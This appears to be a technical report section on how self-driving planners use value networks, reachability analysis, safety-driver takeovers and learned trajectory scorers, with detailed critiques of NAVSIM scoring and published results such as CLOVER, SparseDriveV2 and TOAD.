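Â = δ₁ + (γλ)δ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

With λ = 0, only the first surprise counts, which is the one-step method. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the Monte Carlo return minus V(s). Lim and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, with ten steps per second. A surprise 0.6 s later therefore counts half as much as an immediate one, and a surprise 2 s later counts a tenth as much. If a driving mistake leads to a crash five seconds later, most of the penalty for the mistake comes through the value network's estimates for the states in between.

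The system's loss also includes two handwritten terms. After a collision, one pushes the policy towards braking in the 100 steps before the crash. The other pushes it towards accelerating after the car has been stuck for a long time.

The resulting driver scored 80 on a set of 76 CARLA routes, against 75 for Roach. In two towns with dense traffic it scored 95 and 88, against Roach's 84 and 80. These gains provide little evidence about value networks, because Roach has one too. Lim and colleagues kept its design and training settings and changed mainly what the policy outputs. The tests also used the same six towns as the training.

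### How far ahead the forecast reaches

The discount factor γ sets how much of the future a value covers. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 / (1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 gives the same total as 100 undiscounted steps. With steps of 0.1 s, that is a horizon of 10 s. The cut-off is gradual, as the table shows for the same step length.

| γ per step | Horizon | Weight of an event 5 s away | Weight of an event 30 s away |
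|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 61% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 95% | 74% |

γ sets the horizon in steps, so a designer who changes the step length has to change γ to keep the same horizon in seconds. With GIGAFLOW's training steps of 0.3 s, a γ of 0.99 would give a horizon of 30 s, and a 10 s horizon would need a γ of about 0.97.

A discount horizon of ten seconds is long enough to foresee most collisions. It is short for a car that must change lanes before a junction half a minute away, because the penalty for missing the turn is discounted to a twentieth of its size. A larger γ would help, but the network would then have to predict what many other drivers will do over the next half minute, and its training targets would vary much more from drive to drive.

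The horizon also affects how much a crash lowers a state's value. PlanRL's reward, which comes from Roach, gives 1 point per step to a car that matches the desired speed while centered on its route. With γ = 0.99, perfect driving is worth 100 points. A collision at 6 m/s ends the drive and subtracts 7 points, so the value falls by 107, of which 100 is lost future reward. With γ = 0.9, perfect driving would be worth only 10 points, and the same crash would lower the value by 17.

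### A value at the end of a search

A planner can also use a value network while the car is driving. It searches through possible sequences of actions for the next few seconds, adds up the rewards along each sequence and uses the network to estimate the value of the state where it ends. AlphaZero combined search and a value network in a similar way.

Without an estimate of the final state's value, a short search can reject an action whose benefits come after the search ends. Suppose a truck is stuck behind a slower vehicle and loses 0.5 points for each second it is held up. Changing lanes carries a penalty of 2 points and frees the truck after two seconds, during which it still loses points for time. Over three seconds, the truck loses 1.5 points by staying and 3 by changing lanes, so it stays. Every later search gives the same result, and the truck may follow the slower vehicle all the way.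 If a network predicts that the truck will lose another 10 points after the search ends by staying and none by changing lanes, the total losses are 11.5 and 3. The truck then changes lanes, and would do so even if the prediction were wrong by eight points.

*LeTS-Drive* is an early driving system of this kind, and its reward, as discussed earlier, ranks a parked car above a crash. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) first had an existing planner steer a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians. They then trained a value network to predict the total reward the planner collected from each moment to the end of the drive (a Monte Carlo target), and a policy network to copy the planner's actions.

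A later search used both networks. The old planner fixed a path and searched only over acceleration, while the new one searched over steering and acceleration together within 0.3 s. The policy network directed the search towards promising actions, and the value network gave each newly reached situation a starting estimate. This estimate served as a lower bound on the situation's value, because the best driving from there should do at least as well as the old planner, though the bound can fail if the network is wrong.

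| System | Collisions | Reached the goal within 2 minutes | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 0.5% | 99.8% | 43.2 s |
| Policy network alone | 1.2% | 94.6% | 43.5 s |
| Wider search without networks | 1.6% | 77.4% | 33.5 s |
| Wider search with both networks | 0.2% | 99.8% | 29.6 s |

The time saved is large, but the difference in collisions between the first and last rows is only about three drives out of the around 1,000 each system made. Cai and colleagues did not test the two networks separately, so the policy network may account for much of the improvement. On three new maps, the guided search reached the goal at least 99% of the time.

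*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor for motorway driving. The planner chooses only the next three steps of acceleration and lane changes, and a network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning estimates the cost of everything after that. (The paper uses costs to be minimised, where this report uses rewards to be maximised.) The planner must also keep a safe distance with a set probability, so it leaves a larger gap when another vehicle's future position is less certain.

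In simulated traffic that reacted to the truck, this combination had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the versions tested. The other versions were the same planner with no estimate at the end, one that simulated a simple driving policy beyond the third step, and the learned policy without search. Having no collisions in simulation is encouraging, but n drives without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 in n.

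Hamze and colleagues explain why an imperfect value estimate can be good enough. If the network gave the exact value under the best policy, and no safety limits applied after the search, the car could drive optimally by searching a single step ahead. With an approximate value, each further step of search replaces part of the estimate with a calculation, so the car drives better than it would using the estimate alone. The search and the network must use the same discount factor because otherwise they would be solving different problems.

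A planner can also use values before the end of a path. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies a learned value to every waypoint of a candidate path. Earlier methods needed a separate reward model for the waypoints before the last one.

The most realistic test of value networks was in *TreeIRL*, a planner that Motional tried on the roads of Las Vegas. The planner could evaluate the end of each branch with a value network or by simulating a standard car-following rule for the rest of the eight-second plan. The value network tended to make the car too cautious. With otherwise identical settings, the planner took 49 ms with the network and 10 ms with the rule. Both were under the 100 ms limit, but some other combinations with learned networks were far over it. Motional chose the rule, so the planner's good results on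 the road are evidence for search but not for value networks.

The network's caution probably came from its limited input, which described only the car itself and the vehicle ahead. It could not anticipate a car cutting in from the next lane, so it had learned to leave room for one at all times. The search had predictions of the other vehicles' movements, so it did not need to slow the car unless a cut-in was likely.

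### Can the car still avoid failure?

All the values so far forecast a weighted reward, so they depend on how many points a crash costs. *Reachability analysis* needs no such price, because it deals only with whether the car can still avoid failure. The designer writes a function l(s) that is positive while the car is safe and negative once it has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest l on the way ahead if the car acts as well as possible:

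V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

The Bellman equation here uses a minimum instead of a sum, so good moments cannot make up for a bad one. A positive V(s) means that some sequence of actions keeps the car safe, and a negative V(s) means that the car will fail whatever it does.

If l is the gap to the lorry in the earlier example, the slower car's value is 9 m, the gap left when it stops. The faster car needs another 30 m to stop in time, so its value is −30 m. The value is zero at 17.7 m/s, the speed above which the car cannot stop in time. The method also learns from drives without a crash, because passing a cyclist with 30 cm to spare gives an l of 0.3 m.

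Other road users complicate this. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) assumes the worst possible disturbance d at every step, which changes the last term of the formula to max_a min_d V(s′). If d includes everything another driver could physically do, hardly any state on a two-lane road has a positive value, because an oncoming car might swerve at any moment. The designer must therefore decide how far to trust other drivers, and that decision affects the car's behaviour about as much as a penalty would.

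The standard way to compute these values covers the states with a grid, which runs into the curse of dimensionality. Reinforcement learning can estimate them from samples instead, but the equation needs a change first. Applying an ordinary discounted Bellman equation again and again brings any first guess closer to the solution, and the equation above lacks this property. A common repair is

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

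Each application now multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But the present margin also counts towards the value, even when danger lies ahead. The faster car shows this effect with steps of 0.1 s.

| γ | Value of the faster car |
|---|---|
| 1 | −30 m |
| 0.99 | −19 m |
| 0.9 | +20 m |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a car that is certain to crash has a value well above zero. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the most commonly used discounted form a good approximation, but not exact. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an equation whose only solution matches the exact value. In its numerical experiments, the learned boundary between positive and negative values closely matched the one from the standard method.

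A car that maximised this value alone would stay parked, because l is largest there. Reachability therefore works best as a limit on another system, for instance by rejecting any action that leads to a negative value. It helps less once failure is unavoidable. The faster car's −30 m is the extra distance it would need and does not measure how badly anyone would be hurt. The survey adds that the value does not guarantee a return to safety once the car has left the safe region, and that learning a good estimate takes many samples.

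### Takeovers as the signal

A safety driver who takes control also provides a signal that doesn't require anyone to choose a numerical penalty, and takeovers are far more common than crashes. On the road, *TreeIRL* had one safety takeover every 18 miles, and Motional's earlier planner, DriveIRL, had one every 1.4 miles. Simulations of what would have happened without the takeovers showed that many of them had not prevented a collision. A value learned from takeovers therefore partly predicts when a person will feel unsafe, which passengers may care about too.

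The simplest way to use takeovers is to give a reward of 1 point per metre and end the drive at each takeover, so that the value of a state is the expected distance to the next takeover. This reward has a single term, so it needs no weights. A value network can also learn without a reward. The designer assigns a high value to the driver's corrective action and a low value to the action the driver rejected, and temporal-difference updates spread these values to earlier moments. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), a method from 2023, works this way.

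*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) learns from a supervisor's corrections, without a reward or a value network. The method predicts the car's path for the next second, assuming the car repeats its present action, and draws it on the supervisor's screen. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the supervisor takes over with a game controller. The method assumes that the supervisor would also prefer this correction to the car's own action in each of the next few predicted states. One takeover therefore produces several comparisons, including some in dangerous states that the car never entered.

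The policy learns from two losses together. The first makes it copy the supervisor's actions. The second resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of rewards:

−log σ( β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s) )

Here a⁺ is the supervisor's action, a⁻ is the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the loss. Training raises the probability of a⁺ relative to a⁻.

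With a real person supervising in the MetaDrive simulator, the new method's policy completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, which took 12 minutes. PVP's policy completed 46% after the same number of steps. The person drove for 2,900 of the steps with the new method and 4,900 with PVP. When driving alone, the person completed 95% of drives. A policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of recorded human driving, with no takeovers, completed none.

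The number of predicted states matters because a correction is valid only briefly. Steering left may be correct now but wrong half a second later, when the car would already be in the next lane. The best setting in MetaDrive was four steps, or 0.4 s. In separate tests with a neural network as supervisor, the full method completed 81% of drives, copying alone 42%, and the comparisons alone 4%. That network was trained by reinforcement learning over 20 million steps, so only the experiments with a person used no rewards at any stage.

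All the driving was simulated, and the method assumes that the supervisor always knows the right correction. The policy also does not estimate how good a state is, so a planner could not use it to compare the states at the ends of two search branches.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

A learned value is specific to the policy and traffic that produced its training targets. LeTS-Drive's value network predicts the returns of a planner that takes 43 s to reach the goal, although the car guided by the network takes 30 s. A mismatch in traffic can be more serious. Suppose pulling into a gap gains 5 points if the driver behind makes room and loses 1,000 if the driver doesn't and the cars crash. If one driver in 1,000 fails to make room in training, the manoeuvre is worth about 4 points. In a city where one in 100 fails to, it is worth about −5, but the network still predicts 4. Policies trained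 by self-play face this problem whenever they drive among vehicles not controlled by copies of themselves. Hamze and colleagues point out that other drivers respond to the car, so a car that drives differently from the one in training will create different situations.

Training does not correct the network's estimates for situations it never covered, so they can be far from the truth, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates. If ten actions are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points on average, and the planner will choose the action whose value is most overestimated. One remedy is to measure the uncertainty of each estimate and fall back on a safe action when the uncertainty is high. An earlier truck-driving system that Hamze and colleagues describe did this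 and had fewer collisions in unfamiliar conditions, but it took about twice as long to train and needed a threshold set by hand.

Because crashes are rare, the network has few examples of them to learn from. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a crash once in 1,000 attempts and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, so the risk lowers the value by 1 point. Estimating that 1 point to within about 10% from Monte Carlo targets takes about 100,000 attempts, of which about 100 end in a crash. A few hundred attempts will probably include no crashes, so a network trained on them will predict no risk. The errors can also go the other way, since Hamze and colleagues say that policies trained with sparse collision penalties tend to become too cautious.

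Even a value network with no errors would reproduce the faults of its reward, as the lorry example without a collision penalty showed. PlanRL's reward shares Roach's fault of giving full points for waiting at a red light. It also subtracts half a point per step for each metre the car is from the middle of its route. If roadworks force the car to drive 2.5 m to one side at the desired speed, it loses 0.25 points per step. If the roadworks last more than about 19 s, a perfect value network would rate driving past them below crashing immediately at 6 m/s, which loses 7 points and ends the drive. Drifting a metre further from the route would score higher than either, because it also ends the drive but loses only 1 point.

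## Networks that score candidate trajectories

A value network predicts how a drive will go from a given state onwards. Many planners published in 2025 and 2026 use a network for the narrower task of scoring candidate trajectories. A *generator* proposes from a few dozen to many thousands of trajectories for the next few seconds. The network, called the *trajectory scorer*, predicts how good each one is, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

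The scorer learns from an *evaluator*, a program that replays recorded traffic. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a typical arrangement in *iPad*. The evaluator simulates the car following a proposed trajectory for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, then computes a score from collisions, progress and comfort. This requires a record of where the other road users went next, which isn't available during driving, so the scorer has to predict the evaluator's score from the camera images and the car's own motion. Guo and colleagues also train their network to predict the positions of the first road user that each trajectory would hit, which helps it focus on whatever makes a plan dangerous.

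An evaluator can score thousands of trajectories in a scene where the human drove only one, and many of them will end in a collision. The scoring network can therefore learn from many simulated collisions, which recordings of human driving lack. But the other vehicles only replay their recorded motion, so a real driver might have avoided some of these collisions by braking.

### The NAVSIM score

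The most widely used evaluator belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 103,000 training situations and 12,000 test situations from the nuPlan recordings. Its score for a trajectory is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·Comfort) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 1 if the car causes no collision, and otherwise ½ or 0.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, and otherwise 0.
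- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the car gets along its route.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays within the permitted bound, and otherwise 0.
- Comfort is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within set limits, and otherwise 0.

A plan with full marks except for an EP of 0.8 scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 11/12, or about 0.92. If the plan also puts a wheel outside the drivable area, its DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

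The formula combines the two methods described earlier for putting several attributes into one number. Progress, time to collision and comfort form a weighted sum, while collisions and leaving the road act like top-ranked rules, because within a scene no amount of progress can make up for a zero on either. Researchers report the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100 and known as PDMS, and in this average, progress in some scenes can make up for a collision in another. An extra 0.01 of progress adds about 0.004 to a scene's score, so a planner that gains this much in about 230 scenes can cause a collision in one more and keep the same average.

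The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. Nearly all of the points they lose are for progress, where they average 0.875, and almost none are for safety or comfort. A planner can therefore outscore them by driving a little further in each scene.

### A swerve onto the verge

Scoring a plan 0 for leaving the drivable area is a sensible default but a poor rule for emergencies. Xu and colleagues at Waymo, who collected human ratings of rare situations to try to improve on such formulas, object that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an accident. In the second case above, if a scooter rider falls in front of the car, a plan that swerves onto an empty verge scores 0, and so does a plan that runs the rider over. The formula therefore cannot prefer the swerve, even when it is harmless.

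Their other main objection is that the evaluator needs the position and future path of every obstacle. A person or program has to annotate these, which is often impractical for unusual obstacles. A flock of birds in the road has no clear outline or single path, so the time to collision with it is hard to determine. If the annotations omit the birds, a plan that drives straight through them can score 1.

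Xu and colleagues also complain that the score gives too much weight to comfort in an emergency, but this seems less serious. Harsh braking lowers the score by 2/12, or 0.17, while an at-fault collision can reduce it to zero, so the formula would usually favor an uncomfortable trajectory if it avoids a crash.

### What the extended score changes

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of EPDMS, the extended score used in the second version of NAVSIM. EPDMS adds two multiplying factors that can reduce the score to zero, one for driving in the wrong direction and one for ignoring a traffic light. The weighted part gains a term for keeping to the lane, and two comfort terms replace the single one. *History comfort* takes the car's recent motion into account. *Extended comfort* compares the plans made at neighbouring moments, so a car whose plans keep changing loses points.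 Progress and time to collision still have a weight of 5 each, and the other three terms have a weight of 2 each. The plan with an EP of 0.8 and full marks elsewhere now scores 15/16, or 0.94.

The extended score also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording incurred it too. If that driver went onto the verge to avoid the scooter, a plan that does the same no longer scores 0. This answers part of Waymo's objection, but the score now depends on what the human did. If the human braked in time instead, the swerve would still score 0. If the human left the road, the score also doesn't penalise a plan that leaves it on the wrong side for no reason.

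NavHard, a more difficult set of scenes, adds a second stage. The evaluator prepares several follow-up scenes in advance, each starting from a different position the car might have reached. It scores the planner in all of them, gives the most weight to those that start closest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the result by the first score. A planner that scores 0.8 at both stages gets 0.64, which is one reason NavHard results look so low.

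### CLOVER

CLOVER is a good example of this design because Ang and colleagues measured the candidates and the scorer separately. The system takes images from four cameras and proposes 64 trajectories, each a list of eight positions and headings over four seconds. The scorer predicts a sub-score for each part of the NAVSIM formula, which combines them into a total, and the car takes the trajectory with the highest total. The whole process takes about 110 ms on a data-centre processor.

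A generator trained only on recorded driving tends to propose 64 versions of what the human did. If the human kept going, none of the proposals may include braking, so the scorer cannot choose it. The first stage of training therefore adds more targets. For each scene, a program constructs 261 trajectories with different speeds and positions across the road, including stopping, braking hard and deliberately driving off the road. The NAVSIM evaluator scores up to 180 of them, and training uses at most eight that score at least 0.8 and differ from one another. For each target, the loss measures only the distance to the nearest of the 64 proposals, so one proposal can learn to brake while another learns to keep going.

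The second stage alternates between two steps.

1. The generator proposes trajectories, the evaluator scores them, and the scorer learns to predict these sub-scores.
2. A frozen copy of the generator proposes another 64. The scorer picks out the best, and the generator learns to produce something close to each of them, while two further terms hold it near the recorded driving and near the frozen copy's proposals.

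The scorer picks the candidates with the highest totals and also those that no other candidate beats outright. One candidate beats another outright if it is at least as good on every sub-score and better on at least one. A fast plan and a smoother, slower one can both pass this test, so the generator keeps learning both.

The table shows the effect of each stage on the 12,146 test scenes. Scores are out of 100.

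| | Baseline | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 64 candidates | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Candidate that the scorer chose | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Average candidate | 79.7 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Average distance between two candidates | 1.80 | 5.97 | 5.20 |

The first stage spread the candidates out, which improved the best candidate but added many bad ones. The second stage removed much of the bad driving and kept most of the variety. Without the first stage, the second barely improved the result (93.8). The best candidate scores about 5 points more than the one the scorer picks, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the scorer failing to pick the best candidate. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 64 improved the result from 93.9 to 94.5, but 96 candidates gave 94.4.

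CLOVER scores 94.5, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. Its average progress of 0.917 gains it about 1.75 points over the human drivers, but it leaves the drivable area in about 120 test scenes and causes a collision in at least 100 or so, while the human drivers did neither. Because the score is an average, the gain in progress can offset these failures.

CLOVER initially reached 89.3 on the extended score, with an extended comfort of only 35 out of 100. The scorer rates each plan separately, so CLOVER may jump between almost equally good candidates from one moment to the next. Ang and colleagues then added a simpler planner that produces a single trajectory, and penalised candidates for straying from it. Extended comfort rose to 75.5 and the total to 90.4, but progress fell from 92.4 to 86.9. They tried many settings for this penalty, and 90.4 is the best total in that search, so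 they appear to have chosen the settings on the same scenes that they report, which makes 89.3 the safer figure.

### When an imperfect scorer helps

A generator that learns from its own scorer could easily learn the scorer's mistakes. Ang and colleagues give a condition under which it improves anyway. Let p be the share of the current candidates that are truly good, meaning that the evaluator would give them a high score, and let q be the share of good ones among those the scorer selects. If q exceeds p by ξ, and training moves the generator a fraction α of the way towards the selection with an error of at most η, the new share of good candidates is at least

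p + αξ − η

If 35% of the candidates are good, 70% of the selected ones are good, and training moves the generator a fifth of the way toward the selected ones, the share of good candidates rises to 42%, minus the error. The generator can improve even if the network scores many trajectories incorrectly, as long as the selected trajectories are better than average and each update is small.

The figures in the example are close to the measured ones. Across the test scenes, 35.4% of all CLOVER's candidates had a perfect score, compared with 69.7% of those the scorer rated at least 0.95. But these percentages pool all the scenes, while the condition applies to each scene separately. Most candidates are perfect on an empty road, so a scorer that only detected empty roads would produce a large gap in the pooled figures. The previous table is better evidence, since the chosen candidate scored 94.5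 and the average one 82.8 in the same scenes. The scorer can evidently distinguish good plans from bad ones within a scene.

The requirement for small, controlled updates also matters in practice. When the researchers updated the generator and scorer without alternating between them, the score fell from above 93 to below 10. They attribute this to the generator being optimized against a scorer that was imperfect and changing. That is plausible, but they do not report the scorer's predictions during the collapse. If the scorer rated terrible trajectories highly, the generator was exploiting its errors. Otherwise, the training had become unstable.

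In this argument, "good" also means scoring well on NAVSIM, so a generator that satisfies the condition perfectly will still learn never to drive on the verge.

### A fixed list of 262,144 trajectories

CLOVER's generator adapts its candidates to the scene. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask whether a long enough fixed list of candidates would do instead. They first lengthened the list in Hydra-MDP, an older planner that scores a fixed list.

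| Trajectories in the list | Extended score | Memory for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.0 | 9.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 86.3 | 15.5 GB |
| 16,384 | 87.4 | 38.9 GB |
| 32,768 | – | More than the 48 GB available |

Each doubling of the number of candidate trajectories added about half a point or more until memory ran out. SparseDriveV2 works within this limit by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile, which gives the car's speed along the path. From recorded driving, the team extracted 1,024 typical paths and 256 typical speed profiles, which combine into 262,144 trajectories. The network first scores the paths and speed profiles separately, so it needs only 1,280 scores at this stage. It then combines the best paths and profiles and scores the resulting trajectories in detail.

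The shortcut assumes that a good plan consists of a path and a speed that each look good alone. Sun and colleagues note that this does not always hold, since a sharp turn is typically incompatible with a very high speed. The detailed scoring is there to reject such pairs if they pass the first round, but it cannot recover a path that the first round discarded.

SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 on NAVSIM, 2.5 points behind CLOVER, and 90.1 on the extended score, slightly ahead of CLOVER's 89.3. A fixed list of candidates therefore performs nearly as well as generated ones if it is dense enough.

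### From scores to preferences

Predicting a score accurately is a different task from putting the best trajectory first. A scorer that is wrong by 0.3 about every trajectory chooses perfectly, while one that is wrong by 0.02 may confuse the best two. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, propose training on preferences for this reason. Their planner, EMPlan, starts from only 256 fixed trajectories and adjusts each one to the scene. It combines the predicted sub-scores into a reward:

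R = 0.1 log(imitation) + 0.5 log NC + 0.5 log DAC + log((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·Comfort) / 12)

The imitation score measures how closely a trajectory resembles human driving. The logarithms preserve the NAVSIM formula's heavy penalty for a low NC or DAC, because the reward falls without limit as either approaches zero.

After ordinary training, the planner generates candidates and the evaluator scores them. Chen and colleagues keep the quarter that lie closest to the recorded drive. Those with a reward above −0.6 count as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable, while the ones in between serve as a reference. The Bradley–Terry model needs a pair of trajectories for each comparison, but here every trajectory counts on its own. For each one the method computes

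r = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the network now gives to trajectory y and π_ref(y) is the probability it gave before this stage. The loss for a desirable trajectory is 1 − σ(β(r − z)), where z is the average r of the reference group and β sets the sensitivity. Training therefore raises the probability of desirable trajectories relative to the middling ones. For undesirable trajectories the sign inside the brackets is reversed.

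The score rose from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues did not test the same amount of extra training without preferences, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the preferences. The preferences also contain no new information about what people want, since they come from the NAVSIM formula and two thresholds. With these thresholds, a plan can fail the time-to-collision check and still be placed in the desirable group, which the paper describes as strictly safe. A plan that fails this check but is otherwise perfect has a reward of log(7/12), or −0.54, before the imitation term, and it enters the desirable group if it closely resembles the human drive.

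### Searching for a higher score

All these planners use the scorer only to pick from a list of candidate trajectories. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) treats the scorer as a reward function and searches, while the car is driving, for trajectories that maximise it. (This team is from the research laboratory Valeo.ai and is not the Waymo team also cited under Xu.) Their method, TOAD, needs no further training.

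1. Take the trajectory that an existing planner has chosen and convert it into eight accelerations and eight turning rates.
2. Draw 64 random variations.
3. Score each one, subtracting a penalty for discomfort and another for departing from the planner's choice.
4. Keep the best eight, and draw the next 64 from a distribution fitted to them.
5. After five rounds, compare the average of the final distribution with the original trajectory, and drive whichever scores higher.

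Searching over accelerations and turning rates, instead of positions, ensures that a car can physically follow every variation. If the planner and the scorer share their image processing, the search adds only 1.9 ms.

DrivoR is a planner whose design CLOVER also uses. With DrivoR's scorer, the search raised iPad's NavHard score from 34.7 to 49.8 and DrivoR's own score from 54.6 to 56.3. On the easier NAVSIM test, DrivoR had little room to improve, and its score rose from 94.6 to 94.7.

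### Maximising a scorer's mistakes

As with value networks, choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. If the scorer's errors are independent, the highest score among 64 equally good trajectories will be about 2.3 standard deviations too high on average, and among 262,144 about 4.6. For a long list, the real bias is smaller because similar trajectories get similar scores, but a search guided by the scores can move towards the trajectories with the largest errors. This resembles reward hacking with written rewards, except that the fault is in the network's estimate and can occur even if the formula behind it is perfect.

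Xu and colleagues at Valeo.ai tested this by giving three planners a new scorer. The scorer only re-ranked the planner's own candidates in one setup and guided a search in the other. The scorers from GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 had learned from fixed lists of trajectories, while DrivoR's had learned from whatever trajectories its generator produced. The table gives the scores on NavHard.

| Scorer | Planner | Planner alone | Re-ranking | Search |
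|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-A | iPad | 34.7 | 34.5 | 23.9 |
| GTRS-A | Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| GTRS-A | DrivoR | 54.6 | 38.2 | 24.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | iPad | 34.7 | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | DrivoR | 54.6 | 39.0 | 40.1 |
| DrivoR | iPad | 34.7 | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| DrivoR | Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 37.3 | 49.7 |

The results with the GTRS-A scorer clearly show exploitation. The scorer ranked iPad's candidates about as well as iPad did, but searching with it lost more than 10 points, so the search must have found trajectories that the scorer rated highly and the evaluator did not. A ranking test on iPad's candidates would not have revealed this weakness.

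SparseDriveV2's scorer has a different problem, which is that it did badly as soon as it was given candidates from outside its own list. Search did somewhat better than re-ranking, probably because the penalty kept the search close to the planner's original choice. The paper attributes the failure of both scorers to their training on fixed lists, which didn't expose them to other trajectories. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper tested only one scorer that wasn't trained on a fixed list, and that scorer differs from the others in more than its training data.

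Even the good scorer is sometimes wrong. TOAD never returns a trajectory that its own objective rates below the original, yet the evaluator's score was lower than the original's in 18% to 28% of NAVSIM scenes and 21% to 35% of NavHard scenes. Most of these losses were small reductions in progress, but the score fell by more than 0.1 in 5% to 17% of NavHard scenes. In tests with iPad, the score peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Removing the penalty for departing from the original plan lowered DrivoR's result by 4.5 points.

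The team also tried two safeguards for the weaker scorers. The search stopped once the scorer's confidence in its best trajectories had fallen by a fifth, and the car used a new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. With these safeguards, DrivoR scored 54.2 and 54.8 instead of 24.7 and 40.1. They prevented the search from doing harm, but DrivoR did no better than it did without a search.

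### Does a high score predict good driving?

In NAVSIM, the car drives for four seconds and other road users don't react to it. On a real road, its first plan affects what the driver behind does, and small errors lead it into situations that no human driver in the recordings encountered. Xu and colleagues at Valeo.ai cite a strong correlation, reported by NAVSIM's developers, between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop results. Their own tests in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next, allow a rough check of that correlation. None of the planners had trained for HUGSIM. The last column below averages their results over HUGSIM's four datasets with equal weight. The NAVSIM scores of UniAD and LTF, two older planners, come from Ang and colleagues.

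| System | NAVSIM | NavHard | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 31 |
| LTF | 83.8 | – | 24 |
| PDM-Closed | 89.1 | 56.6 | – |
| GTRS-A | 90.4 | 45.4 | 31 |
| CLOVER | 94.5 | 48.3 | – |
| DrivoR | 94.6 | 54.6 | 34 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 94.7 | 56.3 | 37 |

The best planners on NAVSIM are also the best in HUGSIM, but the gap between two planners' NAVSIM scores is a poor guide to the gap in HUGSIM. UniAD and LTF differ by 0.4 on NAVSIM and by about 7 in HUGSIM. UniAD scores 11 points less than DrivoR on NAVSIM, yet narrowly beats it on two of HUGSIM's four datasets. The search added 0.1 to DrivoR's NAVSIM score. In HUGSIM, it added 10 points on one dataset but slightly lowered the score on another because the car drove too cautiously.

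Absolute safety scores carry over even less well. DrivoR's collision sub-score is 99 out of 100 on NAVSIM but between 44 and 64 in HUGSIM. The scenes and the artificial images account for some of the drop, so the missing reactions don't explain all of it.

Planners rank differently even across NAVSIM's own tests. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of other road users, trails CLOVER by 5 points on the ordinary test but leads it by 8 on NavHard. In the comparison by CLOVER's developers, CLOVER and DrivoR tied for the best NavHard result with 48.3. The Valeo.ai comparison gives DrivoR 54.6, presumably for a different version, and lists several other planners above 48.3, including DriveFuture with 55.5. A difference of half a point between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one planner is better.

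Planners can also learn directly from their closed-loop mistakes, which gives them practice in situations their own choices have caused. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a planner that scores a fixed list of candidate trajectories drive in simulated nuPlan traffic, and look for the moments before something went wrong. If one of the candidates would still have avoided the problem, they train the network to score it highly. They discard moments when no candidate would have avoided it, because the network cannot learn from them which candidate to choose. They also repeat earlier corrections so that the network does not forget them.

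### How a scorer differs from a value function

Ang and colleagues call CLOVER's scorer a closed-loop value estimator, but they say that the system never interacts with an environment and is not a reinforcement learning method. The loop is between the generator and the scorer during training. Unlike a value function, the scorer predicts the quality of a single trajectory over four seconds and does not account for what happens afterward.

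The short horizon makes the scorer much easier to train. The evaluator can compute the exact target for every trajectory immediately, without waiting for the end of a drive or relying on the network's own estimates for later states. However, the score doesn't reflect problems that develop slowly. At 15 m/s, a plan covers 60 m, so a car in the wrong lane for an exit 450 m ahead can get a full score for staying there until the exit is almost within that distance. NavHard's second stage extends the evaluation by another few seconds, somewhat like a value estimate at the end of a search, but CLOVER's scorer does not learn to predict its result.

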